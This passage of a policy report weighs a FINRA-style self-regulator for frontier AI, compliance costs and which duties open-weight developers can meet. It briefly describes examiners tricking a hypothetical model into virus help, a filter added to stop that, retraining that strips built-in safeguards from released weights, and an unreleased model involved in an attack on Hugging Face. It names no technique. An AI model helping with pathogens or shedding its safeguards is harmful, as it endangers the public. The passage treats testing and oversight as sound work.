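Hassabis's idea attracted the widest support. Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI?* that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it and that Altman and Musk spoke favorably of it. Even David Sacks, who has generally opposed technology regulation, preferred it to direct government control. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio objected to making the tests voluntary at first and wanted a precise timetable for making them compulsory.

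The Trump administration was still "reportedly considering" a FINRA-style body in early September, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). Four weeks later, the administration announced the Accord, which did not create such a body. OpenAI has kept promoting its own route to a national standard. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) presented the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the groundwork for that standard.

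### How a FINRA for AI would work

Most supporters of a FINRA for AI have said little about how it would operate from day to day. Thomas has published the most detailed design. In April, *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposed giving every member company a board seat and charging the companies fees. By July, Thomas preferred elected seats and a levy on computing. Both changes would weaken any single company's hold on the regulator.

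Congress would make membership compulsory for anyone maintaining a model trained with at least 10^26 operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below that line, so this initial threshold has the same weakness as California's law. The supervising agency could add companies that had plainly organized themselves to avoid the rules. The agency, rather than the members, would update the threshold and eventually replace it with a test of capability. Foreign developers would have to obey the rules but would have no vote. The agency would deal separately with companies that deploy open-weight models.

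Member companies would elect the industry's governors, and independent governors would outnumber them by two or three. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. A candidate for an independent seat would need support from majorities of both the industry governors and the sitting independents. This should keep out candidates friendly to the industry, but it would also let the companies veto an effective critic. The independent majority would also offer limited protection, because on a board of ten independents and eight industry governors, the companies would need to win over only two independents to win a vote.

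Technical staff, some on loan from developers, would draft the rules, and the agency would have to approve each one. Because members might write only enough rules to satisfy the law, the agency could demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and impose its own if the members' version was inadequate. In finance, minor changes take effect as soon as an SRO publishes them, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. An AI regulator could use the same fast track to update its tests, since a test becomes useless once every new model gets full marks.

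Examiners would look at how a developer chose its training data, trained its model and monitored it after release. Even models used only by the developer's own staff would have to pass safety tests. This requirement could have covered the unreleased OpenAI model involved in July's attack on Hugging Face. Each developer would appoint safety officers to sign off on the tests. If the officers needed a licence from the SRO, they would risk losing it by approving a false result, but could still use it at another employer if their company pushed them out.

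When examiners found a violation, they would first try to agree on a remedy with the developer. If that failed, the self-regulatory organization (SRO) would hold a formal hearing. The developer could appeal to the SRO's board, then to the agency and finally to a federal court. The agency could also act against a developer directly, which would give the SRO a reason not to delay a case.

This work would require highly paid staff. Thomas assumes that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year and would fund the regulator through a levy on companies that supply computing, which would pass the cost on to their customers. If all of the $69.8 billion that Anthropic expects to pay its suppliers in a year went on computing, a levy of 0.1 per cent would raise about $70 million, enough for 70 engineers. For comparison, FINRA's annual budget is $1.3 billion.

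### One model under review

A hypothetical company, Alder, wants to launch a new model on 1 June. Thomas does not fix the length of a review, so this example uses the 30 days that Hassabis suggests. Alder's staff have used the model since April, so it has already passed one round of tests. On 2 May Alder notifies the SRO and gives its examiners access.

The model is unremarkable at hacking but scores above the limit on a test of biological skills. This leads to a second round of testing rather than an automatic refusal. Examiners try to trick the model into helping with a dangerous virus and succeed in 12 of 200 attempts, when the rules in this example allow two. Alder adds a filter that checks the model's answers, and the examiners succeed only once in another 200 attempts. Alder launches the model on 22 June, three weeks late, and accepts stricter monitoring.

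Alder might instead argue that the 12 answers contained only what a biology student could find in a library. The SRO disagrees and refuses the release, and Alder appeals. If the appeals take four months and the model would have stayed competitive for six, Alder loses most of the time it had to sell the model, even if it wins. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggests that Congress set deadlines for such appeals and decide in advance whether a developer may launch with temporary safeguards during the appeal. If Alder ignored the process and launched anyway, the SRO could suspend the model and fine the company.

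Under OpenAI's plan, Alder could launch on 1 June whatever the tests found, as long as it published the findings and its response. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the deadline makes this system weakest when CAISI is busiest. If CAISI can finish three evaluations in a month and five developers each submit a model, two of the models may launch without a completed evaluation. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead of automatically allowing the developer to launch.

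Anthropic's framework would let officials act against Alder, but it suggests limiting them to four grounds. These include a missing report and an independent evaluator's conclusion that the company's models pose a significant risk of catastrophe. The ground involving an evaluator refers to models "as deployed", so Alder's model might already be on sale by the time officials acted. The framework therefore doesn't guarantee as firm a barrier as Amodei's comparison with an aircraft certificate implies.

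### Can the companies police one another?

Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring brokerage firms over investors, as Kahn recounts. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. In the first year that FINRA had the power to label risky firms as "restricted", it labelled none. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises on securities lawsuits, found at least 13 that deserved the label.

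Thomas replies that scandals have led to improvements in financial SROs. In 1994, researchers found that Nasdaq dealers avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide at customers' expense. The SEC then required more public members on the governing board. After Bernie Madoff's fraud, FINRA set up a whistleblower office. Thomas also expects an AI body to be easier to watch, because it would have perhaps a dozen members instead of more than 3,000, and each would want examiners to scrutinize its rivals.

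A small membership could also make things worse, because a dozen companies can agree to keep standards low more easily than 3,000 can. Each may want its rivals inspected, but they all benefit from a test that everybody passes. The agency's power to write a rule when the members won't is a better safeguard than their rivalry, provided the agency is willing to use it.

Funding creates another conflict of interest. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare it to credit ratings before the 2008 crisis, when companies selling securities paid the agencies that rated them. They would let developers pay for shared testing equipment but keep industry money away from the people who write the standards. Developers would also commit to several years of funding and model access in a single agreement, so that they could not withdraw either after a bad result. Thomas's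 levy deals with part of the problem, because a developer cannot stop paying it when it dislikes the examiners' findings.

### Can a private body hold this power?

Under the US Constitution, Congress cannot give government power to private parties without government oversight. Courts have accepted private regulators that remain subordinate to a public agency. Thomas therefore designed his SRO so that the agency approves every rule and hears appeals.

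The recent case *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* suggests that an appeal after a decision takes effect may not be enough. A federal appeals court concluded at an early stage of the case that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the matter. If courts treated a refused model in the same way, the agency would have to review the evidence itself before the SRO could keep Alder's model off the market.

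The Cato Institute sees this as part of a long trend. In 1934 Congress let stock exchanges largely govern themselves, and an early SEC chairman compared the government's role to a shotgun kept behind the door. Self-regulation fell short, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control over the exchanges' rules and penalties. Each extra approval makes a self-regulatory organization more accountable but slower, and speed is one of the main reasons for having one.

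Cato would therefore divide the work between specialized private bodies and public agencies. One private body would cover cybersecurity under the federal cybersecurity agency, and another would cover biology under the health department. These bodies would design and run tests, but a public agency would make or promptly review any decision to block a model. Because developers might look for the most lenient body, Cato wants CAISI to set a minimum standard for all of them.

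Morgan (2026) argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* that FINRA is unconstitutional because the Constitution requires officers who wield executive power to be appointed through a process that involves the president and Congress, and FINRA's examiners and rule-writers were not. Morgan's employer, the Washington Legal Foundation, made the same argument to a court in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. FINRA continues to operate, but a court that accepted this argument would also rule out a close copy of FINRA for AI.

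The argument threatens the feature of the SRO that Thomas values most, its independence from the president. The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets the president remove the heads of independent agencies at will. Thomas wants a private board because the president could not dismiss it. But the more freedom this board has from the president, the more it resembles the unaccountable power that Morgan describes. Congress could reduce the legal risk by leaving the final decision on a model to the agency, though the president's appointees would then control the decisions that matter most.

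### Who would supervise it?

The SEC knows more about supervising SROs than any other agency, but Thomas doubts that it could do the job for AI. It lacks the security arrangements for classified tests and the technical staff to judge whether a model could help design a pathogen. The SEC could still check that the SRO had followed its own procedures and leave the tests to scientists, which would be enough for routine oversight. But to rule on Alder's appeal, the SEC would have to decide whether 12 answers about a virus were dangerous.

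Thomas would instead build the supervisor around the part of CAISI that tests models. CAISI has the right expertise, but its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, Kahn reported. The administration had already replaced its first choice for the job, who had once worked for Anthropic. A draft House bill implies funding of about $100 million a year, according to Khan. That would pay for 100 engineers at Thomas's benchmark salary and leave nothing for secure computers.

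Khan also questions whether private evaluators are necessary. Governments tend to use them when there are too many products for officials to inspect, but there are only about five frontier developers. Officials could test the models themselves, without the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays its own assessor.

A regulator with early access to every leading model would also become a target for spies. Nguyen and colleagues note that FINRA has never had to handle findings that were themselves national secrets. They recommend deciding, before the first classified finding, who may see which results. Otherwise, the security agencies could gradually absorb the regulator, or fear of leaks could keep it from examining the models' most dangerous skills.

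### When rivals agree to slow down

Competing companies that agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law and being sued by their customers, even if they believe the product is dangerous. But an AI developer that delays a model alone may lose customers to a less careful rival. Thomas recounts that Anthropic gave this reason for dropping a safety commitment, complaining that competitors were "blazing ahead".

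On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development. Similar public statements alone do not prove an agreement, so the subscribers will need more evidence. A slowdown organized by Hassabis's standards body would be much easier to challenge in court, because the companies would be coordinating openly.

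Thomas wants Congress to exempt safety coordination from antitrust law. Brokerage firms can already agree on standards of conduct through FINRA because Congress provided for self-regulatory organizations in securities law. But this protection has limits. In 1963 the Supreme Court held that a Texas dealer could sue under antitrust law after the New York Stock Exchange made its members cut their private telephone lines to his firms without giving him a reason or a hearing. An AI regulator that refused a model without a fair hearing might face a similar case.

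Congress would also have to define what the companies may discuss. Testers from rival companies need to share how a model came to produce dangerous information, but they do not need to discuss prices. Launch dates are harder to regulate, because customers cannot tell a delay for safety from one meant to limit competition. Thomas suggests that until Congress acts, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that can shield participants from antitrust claims.

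### Congress

In September 2026 the Senate briefly looked ready to act. Gold (2026) reported on 10 September, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within days. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the draft would let the government block unsafe models and would impose a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. It would also override state AI laws.

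Less than a week later, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the November elections had almost gone. They reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that by the end of the month the negotiations had stalled and it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a joint bill before the elections.

Other senators tried to pass AI bills without a recorded vote, which the Senate allows only if no senator objects. John Kennedy, a Republican, failed to get this consent in mid-September for the AI Emergency Button Act, a "kill switch" bill, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On 1 October, Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that a Republican objection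 had since blocked an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Democrat, who promised to keep pushing it. These defeats do not show how many senators would support either bill in an ordinary vote.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would make developers put advanced models through an Energy Department testing programme before deploying them. A developer that refused would face fines of at least $1 million a day. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two senators pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that senators did not expect Hawley's bill, Kennedy's bill or Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence to advance.

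The main point of negotiation is whether a federal law should replace state rules on frontier safety. OpenAI wants it to. Anthropic would accept this only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the toughest measures in its own framework. Khan worries about the timing, because Congress can cancel California's law in a day but CAISI may need years to develop reliable tests. Developers would have almost no binding American safety rules in the meantime. Congress could avoid this by keeping the state laws in force until the federal regulator had started work.

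Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then expire and must be reintroduced. The new committee chairs can hold hearings and subpoena developers' records, which gives Congress some of a bank examiner's access without a new law. The Senate's new leaders can also schedule a proper vote on mandatory testing. But most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, and Congress needs two-thirds majorities in both houses to overcome a veto by Trump. Supporters may therefore have to offer the president something, such as an override of state laws, or attach the testing rules to legislation the White House needs, such as the annual defence bill.

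## How much would compliance cost, and would it keep smaller developers out?

The tests, reports and audits in current laws and proposals would probably add only a few per cent to the costs of a company that can afford to train a frontier model. A start-up with $100 million in revenue could find the same requirements very expensive. Evidence from banking and data protection suggests that rules often cost small firms proportionately more, but the evidence on whether they keep new firms out is much weaker. Companies that publish their models' weights may be especially sensitive to compliance costs, because many earn so little from publishing that a modest extra cost could lead them to stop.

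### What a developer would pay for

A bank-style regime would add seven kinds of cost: safety staff who can test a model and challenge its launch; computing and outside experts for the tests; an independent auditor; protection of the model's weights and the developer's internal systems from thieves; reports for the authorities; lawyers to work out what the rules require; and possibly a delay while somebody checks a finished model. An open-weight developer may be unable to perform some duties however much it spends.

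The table shows a hypothetical programme costing $20 million a year. Every amount is an assumption, though the staff cost is based on Thomas's estimate that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year.

| Item | What the money buys | Assumed annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | Eight specialists | $8 million |
| Evaluations | Computing, and experts in biology and hacking | $2 million |
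| Outside audit | Ten people for about three months, plus expenses | $3 million |
| Security | Protection for weights and internal systems | $4 million |
| Reporting | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports | $1 million |
| Legal work | Advice and dealings with regulators | $2 million |
| Release delay | Nothing | Depends on lost sales |

The audit is hard to price because audits can involve very different amounts of work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes four levels of assurance and recommends giving auditors "deep, secure access to non-public information" so that they can check a company's claims about its safety and security. An audit limited to reading a preselected set of documents, as Google proposes, would cost far less.

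Large developers already pay voluntarily for much of what a new law would require, so complying might add only a few million dollars to their costs, but a newcomer might have to build the whole compliance programme.

### Estimates for Europe and the United States

The Future Society, a nonprofit that wanted strict rules for general-purpose models, published an itemized estimate while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) calculated the cost of complying with a European Parliament draft that the nonprofit considered the toughest version under discussion. It assumed that each model would need five extra staff for at least three months, at San Francisco salaries, plus outside evaluations and a flat €360,000 for technical documents and a quality-management system.

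The total compliance cost was about €0.8 million for a model trained with 10^24 operations and €1.4 million for one trained with 10^26. Investment was €61 million in the smaller model and almost €2 billion in the larger one, so compliance fell from 1.34 per cent of investment to 0.07 per cent. The burden relative to investment was about 19 times as heavy for the smaller model's developer, though still light.

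These percentages are low partly because The Future Society counted the full purchase price of the chips and other hardware as investment in a single model. If a developer could rent that hardware for a tenth of the price, compliance would be about 0.6 per cent of the larger model's cost. The Future Society also assumed that developers already had teams looking for dangerous behaviour, and it left out the cost of protecting weights or delaying a release.

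Many of the larger cost estimates in the European debate concern companies that use AI in sensitive areas such as hiring or education, which the Act calls high-risk. The Center for Data Innovation used the European Commission's impact assessment to calculate that the Act would cost European businesses €31 billion over five years. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate that compliance could account for up to 17 per cent of an AI system's total cost, and another that it could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system. An expense of €400,000 would be significant for a small software company but negligible for one spending hundreds of millions on a model.

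Estimates of compliance cost can vary widely with the method used. The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform describes a study that calculated the Act's cost for small firms in several ways. One method gave €301,200, more than ten times the result of another.

American estimates have focused on paperwork. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) examines a proposed federal rule that would have required developers of advanced models to report to the Commerce Department every quarter. The department expected this to take a total of 5,000 hours a year for at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each if all 15 had to report. Industry groups called the estimate far too low, and one technology executive suggested a cost of $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company.

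Rinehart also prompted three chatbots to act as compliance officers, and their estimates of the first year's work ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. These estimates are weak evidence, but official figures can be poor too. Rinehart cites a review of 200 federal paperwork estimates that found one was too low by as much as $270 million and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

The documents that California's SB 53 requires should take more work than a quarterly form. Even at ten times the executive's highest figure, the paperwork would cost about $8 million a year, less than 2 per cent of the $500 million in revenue at which the law's heavier duties begin.

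Paperwork should also become cheaper. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect future AI systems to do many compliance tasks cheaply and on their own. A start-up could then prepare its reports with tools similar to Google's, which would weaken the fixed-cost argument. AI would help less with audits that require staff interviews, or with mandatory waiting periods before release.

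### One programme, several percentages

Either side can make the assumed $20 million programme look large or small by choosing what to compare it with.

| Compared with | Amount | Share taken by $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| A large developer's annual revenue | $50 billion | 0.04% |
| A small developer's annual revenue | $100 million | 20% |
| A training budget | $1 billion | 2% |

The same compliance cost could equal 20 per cent of a start-up's revenue and 2 per cent of its training budget. A start-up with $100 million in revenue can plan $1 billion of training only if investors supply most of the money, and an extra 2 per cent is unlikely to deter investors who believe in the company. A start-up that relies on its sales would lose a fifth of its revenue and probably all of its profit. Revenue is therefore the better comparison for a company that funds itself, while the training budget is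 better for judging whether the rules would deter a developer with enough money to compete at the frontier.

A $1 billion training budget is realistic for the next generation of models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) projects from past growth that single training runs for large frontier models will cost more than that by 2027. But "training budget" can mean spending on the final run alone or on all research computing. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found that developers use most of their research computing on experiments and other work besides the final run. If the final run accounted for a fifth of a company's spending on research computing, a compliance cost equal to 2 per cent of the run's cost would be only 0.4 per cent of that spending.

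In the extreme case, DeepSeek's V3, the programme would cost more than three times the reported price of the final training run. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, object that this price leaves out the cost of R1, a stronger model that DeepSeek used to improve V3. When a developer advertises a very low training cost, regulation looks ruinously expensive by comparison, even if the developer spent far more on its research overall.

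### Thirty days without sales

A compulsory 30-day review could cost a large developer more than the rest of the programme. Suppose the company with $50 billion in revenue expects a new model to raise its sales by 10 per cent, or about $417 million a month. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic kept 40 per cent of its revenue in 2025 after paying to run its models. At that share, a month's delay would cost the company $167 million, more than eight times the assumed annual cost of the programme. The company would bear that cost again for every model the review delayed.

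On the same assumptions, the company with $100 million in revenue loses about $330,000. Both companies lose about 0.33 per cent of their annual revenue, so the delay does not favour the larger one the way a fixed cost does.

A start-up with nothing else to sell is worse off, because it earns nothing while it waits but still has to pay its staff and rent its computers. If these cost $10 million a month, it needs another $10 million from investors for each month of delay. A developer of any size loses less if its rivals also have to wait, or if it would have spent that time testing the model anyway.

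### Small banks and missing banks

Small American banks often complain that compliance costs them more than it costs their larger rivals. Dahl, Meyer and Neely tested this claim in the St. Louis Fed's *Scale Matters* (2016). They used a survey in which state supervisors asked banks how much they spent on compliance in 2014, including staff, data processing, auditing, consultants and lawyers. After they removed unsuitable answers, 469 banks remained.

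Banks with less than $100 million in assets spent an average of $163,800 on compliance, or 8.7 per cent of their non-interest expenses. Banks with $1 billion to $10 billion in assets spent $1.8 million, or 2.9 per cent. The economists found no sign in supervisors' confidential ratings that the larger banks spent a smaller share because they complied less well. But the banks reported their own costs, and the small ones had a reason to exaggerate.

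Judging by the averages, the larger banks' total expenses were about 33 times those of the smallest, but their compliance costs were only 11 times as high. Compliance was therefore partly a fixed cost. If it had been entirely fixed, it would have made up about 0.3 per cent of the larger banks' expenses instead of 2.9 per cent.

Newer surveys show a similar gap. From 2015 to 2024, the smallest banks spent roughly 11 to 15.5 per cent of their payroll on compliance, while the largest surveyed spent 6 to 10 per cent, according to the ABA Banking Journal. *Too Small to Scale*, from the state supervisors' association (CSBS), uses these results to argue for lighter rules for small banks. The surveys covered only operating banks, so they can't show how many others never opened.

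An average of more than 130 new banks opened each year from 1976 to 2009, but only four opened from 2010 to 2015, after the financial crisis. In *Where Are All the New Banks?*, Adams and Gramlich (2014) tried to separate the effect of new regulation from that of a weak economy and very low interest rates, which reduce what a new bank can earn by lending. They modeled where and when banks opened using county data on population, incomes and other conditions, and included a separate variable for the years from 2010, when Congress passed the main post-crisis banking law.

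The model predicted 136 new banks for 2006. With the economic conditions of 2013 and no new regulation, it predicted 34, so at least three-quarters of the decline would have happened anyway. With the conditions of 2006 and the post-2010 variable switched on, it predicted 9, a drop of about 94 per cent. The two drops add up to more than 100 per cent because either change could have discouraged the same founder.

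Regulation might still have mattered a lot. The post-2010 variable captures everything that changed around then, including how risky banking looked to investors, so Adams and Gramlich could only place regulation's own effect between zero and 93 per cent. Existing banks also became much less likely to open branches in new areas, which suggests that special restrictions on new banks were not the whole cause. But the Kansas City Fed points out that few banks opened even after growth and bank profits had improved.

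Adams and Gramlich also found that the median state charged $3,000 to file an application to open a bank and required founders to raise $1.5 million in capital. A new AI developer likewise spends far less on compliance reports than on computers.

### The middle of the range

Mid-sized firms can carry a heavier compliance burden than the smallest ones. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi and Zhang measured compliance costs across the economy by identifying the job tasks that concern regulation and calculating how much firms pay people to do them. As a share of wages, these costs were highest at firms with about 500 employees, where they were 47 per cent higher than at the smallest firms and 18 per cent higher than at the largest.

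Trebbi, Zhang and Michael Simkovic explain the pattern in a summary for the Cato Institute. The government exempts small firms from many rules, while the largest firms can hire specialists and spread their cost over a bigger business. The average firm spent between 1.3 and 3.3 per cent of its wage bill on compliance, depending on which tasks the researchers counted. These figures do not separate out the cost of setting up a compliance system, so they may understate the obstacle to a new firm. The pattern still gives AI legislators a reason to worry about developers that have just outgrown an exemption.

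### What happened after Europe's privacy law

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is in some ways a closer comparison than banking because it applied to software developers, many of them very small. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law caused about a third of the available apps to leave and reduced the rate of new arrivals by 47.2 per cent. The number of new apps that became popular fell almost as sharply, so the losses included apps that people would have wanted.

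In a University of Oxford (2022) response, Kollnig and Binns disputed whether the GDPR caused a third of the apps in Google's store to disappear. Google had begun a large purge of outdated and low-quality apps at about the same time. Its store lost 116,654 apps in a single day in March 2018, almost two months before the law took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, had no comparable drop. It is therefore hard to accept that the GDPR alone caused Google's loss.

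It is less of a problem for the developers' own accounts. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers in 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These figures may be too low because the survey missed developers who had left the business.

Another study found that the GDPR helped large suppliers, at least for a while. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and measuring visitors. A week after the law took effect, the websites' use of these suppliers had fallen by 15 per cent. The websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, especially Google and Facebook, and market concentration rose by 17 per cent.

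Small suppliers could lose business even if they could afford to comply, because their customers thought a famous company was better or legally safer. The same could happen in AI. For example, a hospital choosing between two audited models might pick the one from the company with the larger legal department.

By the end of 2018, the use of suppliers and market concentration had returned to their earlier levels, except in advertising, where concentration was still 6.3 per cent higher. This is only partly reassuring, because regulators issued few fines that year and website owners may have relaxed their compliance when they saw so little enforcement.

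### Why a small cost can stop an open release

Janßen and colleagues assume that a developer launches an app only if it expects the revenue to exceed the cost. The same reasoning applies to publishing a model's weights, except that the developer has already paid for training and cannot get the money back. A company that cares only about profit will publish if:

B − L > K

B is what publishing brings in, such as licence fees and new customers. L is the profit lost when hosts sell the same model. K is the extra cost of publishing, including compliance.

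Two hypothetical developers each have $100 million in revenue and a newly trained model. The closed developer expects to make $40 million from selling access, after running costs. A $5 million safety review would reduce this to $35 million, and it would still launch. The open-weight developer expects publishing the weights to bring in $12 million but lose it $9 million in sales, because some customers would use other companies that host the model. The same review would turn its $3 million gain into a $2 million loss, so it would keep the weights private.

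This result holds only if publication triggers the review. Moonshot publishes its models and also sells access to them, so it might need a review whether or not it published the weights. The cost would then reduce its profit without affecting its decision to publish. Extra duties for published models would affect that decision directly. A nonprofit such as Ai2, which publishes models for researchers, has little sales revenue to cover either cost.

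Uncertainty can discourage a release more than a known fee does. If the open-weight developer sees a 1 per cent chance of a $500 million lawsuit, its expected loss is $5 million, again more than the $3 million it hoped to gain. One of the German app developers reported removing several small apps because the legal position was unclear.

Some companies gain enough indirectly that such costs hardly matter. Nvidia can give models away because people need chips to run them. *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects, describes Nvidia as the company best placed to support open models in the near term, but warns that it could stop if its models competed too much with those of its biggest customers. The essay predicts that fewer companies will publish models near the frontier, because training is starting to cost billions of dollars and companies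 earn more by selling their best models. If open releases became rarer after a new law, researchers would therefore struggle, as Adams and Gramlich did, to tell what the law had caused.

The essay's solution is for many companies to pay jointly for open models they all need. They could also share the cost of compliance. If 50 companies split the assumed $20 million a year, each would pay $400,000.

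### Exempting small developers

A law can spare small developers most of these costs by exempting them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) concludes that neither California's law nor New York's was designed to cover small developers, and New York's bill also excluded universities' academic research. An open-weight start-up with $100 million in revenue would not need a $20 million programme to comply with either law. But if its model crossed California's computing threshold, the start-up would still have to publish a report on the model and notify the state of serious incidents, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*.

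How well a threshold protects small firms depends on what it measures. Ball and Ramakrishnan note in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that critics expected a test based on computing alone to cover more and more companies as computing became cheaper. Casper and colleagues would not count the cost of open models and data that a developer downloads free from others, so a start-up that adapted one of Moonshot's models would not have to count Moonshot's training as its own. They would also exclude work done only to reduce risks to society, so that testing a model more carefully could not push a company over the threshold.

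A sudden threshold can make growth unprofitable for companies just below it. Suppose the whole $20 million compliance programme begins at $500 million in revenue. A developer that grows from $490 million to $510 million and keeps 40 per cent of the extra sales makes another $8 million, but must spend $20 million on compliance. It would need $50 million in extra sales to cover that cost. Legislators could avoid this by introducing the duties in stages, perhaps starting with reports and adding audits at a higher revenue.

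Exemptions based on size also do not help open releases by large companies. An executive deciding whether to publish a model's weights will compare the cost of compliance with what the release would earn, not with the company's total revenue. A company with $50 billion in revenue can afford a $5 million review, but it may still refuse to pay that for a release worth $3 million.

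## Which duties can the developer of an open-weight model perform?

Before releasing a model's weights, a company can test the model, document it and protect it from theft. After release, the company cannot perform duties that require control over copies on other people's machines. A size exemption or a larger budget helps a developer with duties that cost too much, but not with these. The effect of a bank-style rulebook on open models therefore depends on which duties legislators choose and whom they make responsible.

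### Before and after publication

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed minimum standards that resemble many of today's plans. Developers would assess a model's risks, let outside experts examine it, use the results to decide how to release it, and respond to new information afterwards. An open-weight developer can do all of this until release, and can repeat the risk assessment later. But the standards also call for updating a released model's safeguards, which the developer can do only for copies on its own machines.

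| Duty | Can an open-weight developer perform it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model before release | Yes | The developer still holds the only copies |
| Publish a safety framework and model report | Yes | These describe the developer's own work |
| Protect the weights from theft | Until release | Afterwards anyone can download them |
| Report incidents | Partly | The developer sees its own service and what others report |
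| Identify customers | Only on its own service | People can pass copies on |
| Monitor use | Only on its own service | Private copies send nothing back |
| Cut off a dangerous user | Only on its own service | The user already has the weights |
| Correct a released model | Partly | The developer can publish a new version, but cannot make anyone install it |
| Withdraw a model | Partly | The developer can remove its download page, but existing copies keep working |

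An open-weight developer can run every test that a closed developer can, but its model may be less likely to pass. In the earlier example, the hypothetical company Alder's model passed a review after Alder added a filter that checks the answers. The filter is a separate program, so anyone running downloaded weights could leave it out. If Alder wanted to publish the weights, it would have to remove the dangerous skill from the model itself, and examiners would have to check whether further training restored it.

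Safeguards inside the model are fragile too. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that people with the weights can remove them, often with very little computing power. Suppose examiners get dangerous answers in one of 200 attempts with the original model, but in 60 of 200 after a day of retraining. If the rules allow at most two, even after retraining, the developer could not publish the weights. Such a rule would block this model because it is dangerous, and a less capable model could pass. A rule that requires every developer to monitor every user would exclude all open-weight models, however harmless.

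Security still matters before an open release, because the tests may show that the developer should keep the weights private. After release, the main danger is that somebody distributes a sabotaged copy under the developer's name. The developer can publish a digital fingerprint of the genuine files so users can check that their copies match.

California's incident-reporting rule is manageable for open-weight developers because the 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that never hears about an attack doesn't have to report it. The state's emergency office can also receive reports from the public, so a victim or a host could report some of the incidents the developer doesn't know about.

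A developer can ask people to identify themselves before they download a model, but this controls only who gets it from the developer. In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted the weights publicly.

### Where the monitoring duties come from

Banks check their customers because of the Bank Secrecy Act, which the US Congress passed in 1970 to fight money laundering. According to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN, 2026), Congress expanded the law in 1992 to let the Treasury set minimum standards for banks' anti-laundering programmes. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 then made these programmes mandatory and added customer identification.

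The current rules for banks are in *Title 31* of the eCFR, the online text of the federal regulations. A bank's programme needs internal controls, independent testing, a person in charge, staff training and ongoing checks on customers. Before opening an account for an individual, the bank must generally collect a name, date of birth, address and identification number. It must then verify enough of this to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. It must keep the identifying information for five years after the account closes. It must also have procedures that specify when to refuse or close an account.

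The bank also needs to know roughly what each customer normally does. If a café that deposits $3,000 a week suddenly receives ten transfers of $9,000 from abroad and sends the money on the same day, the bank should investigate. If it finds no good explanation, it files a suspicious-activity report with FinCEN. *Regulating tech companies like banks* (Wheeler, 2026) gives the usual threshold for a report as $5,000 and the deadline as 30 days. Financial institutions file more than 4 million such reports a year.

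No bank can catch every launderer, so regulators mainly punish banks for inadequate anti-money-laundering programmes. Wheeler points out that FinCEN fined TD Bank $1.3 billion in 2024 because the bank had neither designed nor staffed its programme for the risks it faced. Among other failures, it had not monitored Zelle and Venmo payments that suggested human trafficking. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance paid $3.4 billion after never filing a suspicious-activity report.

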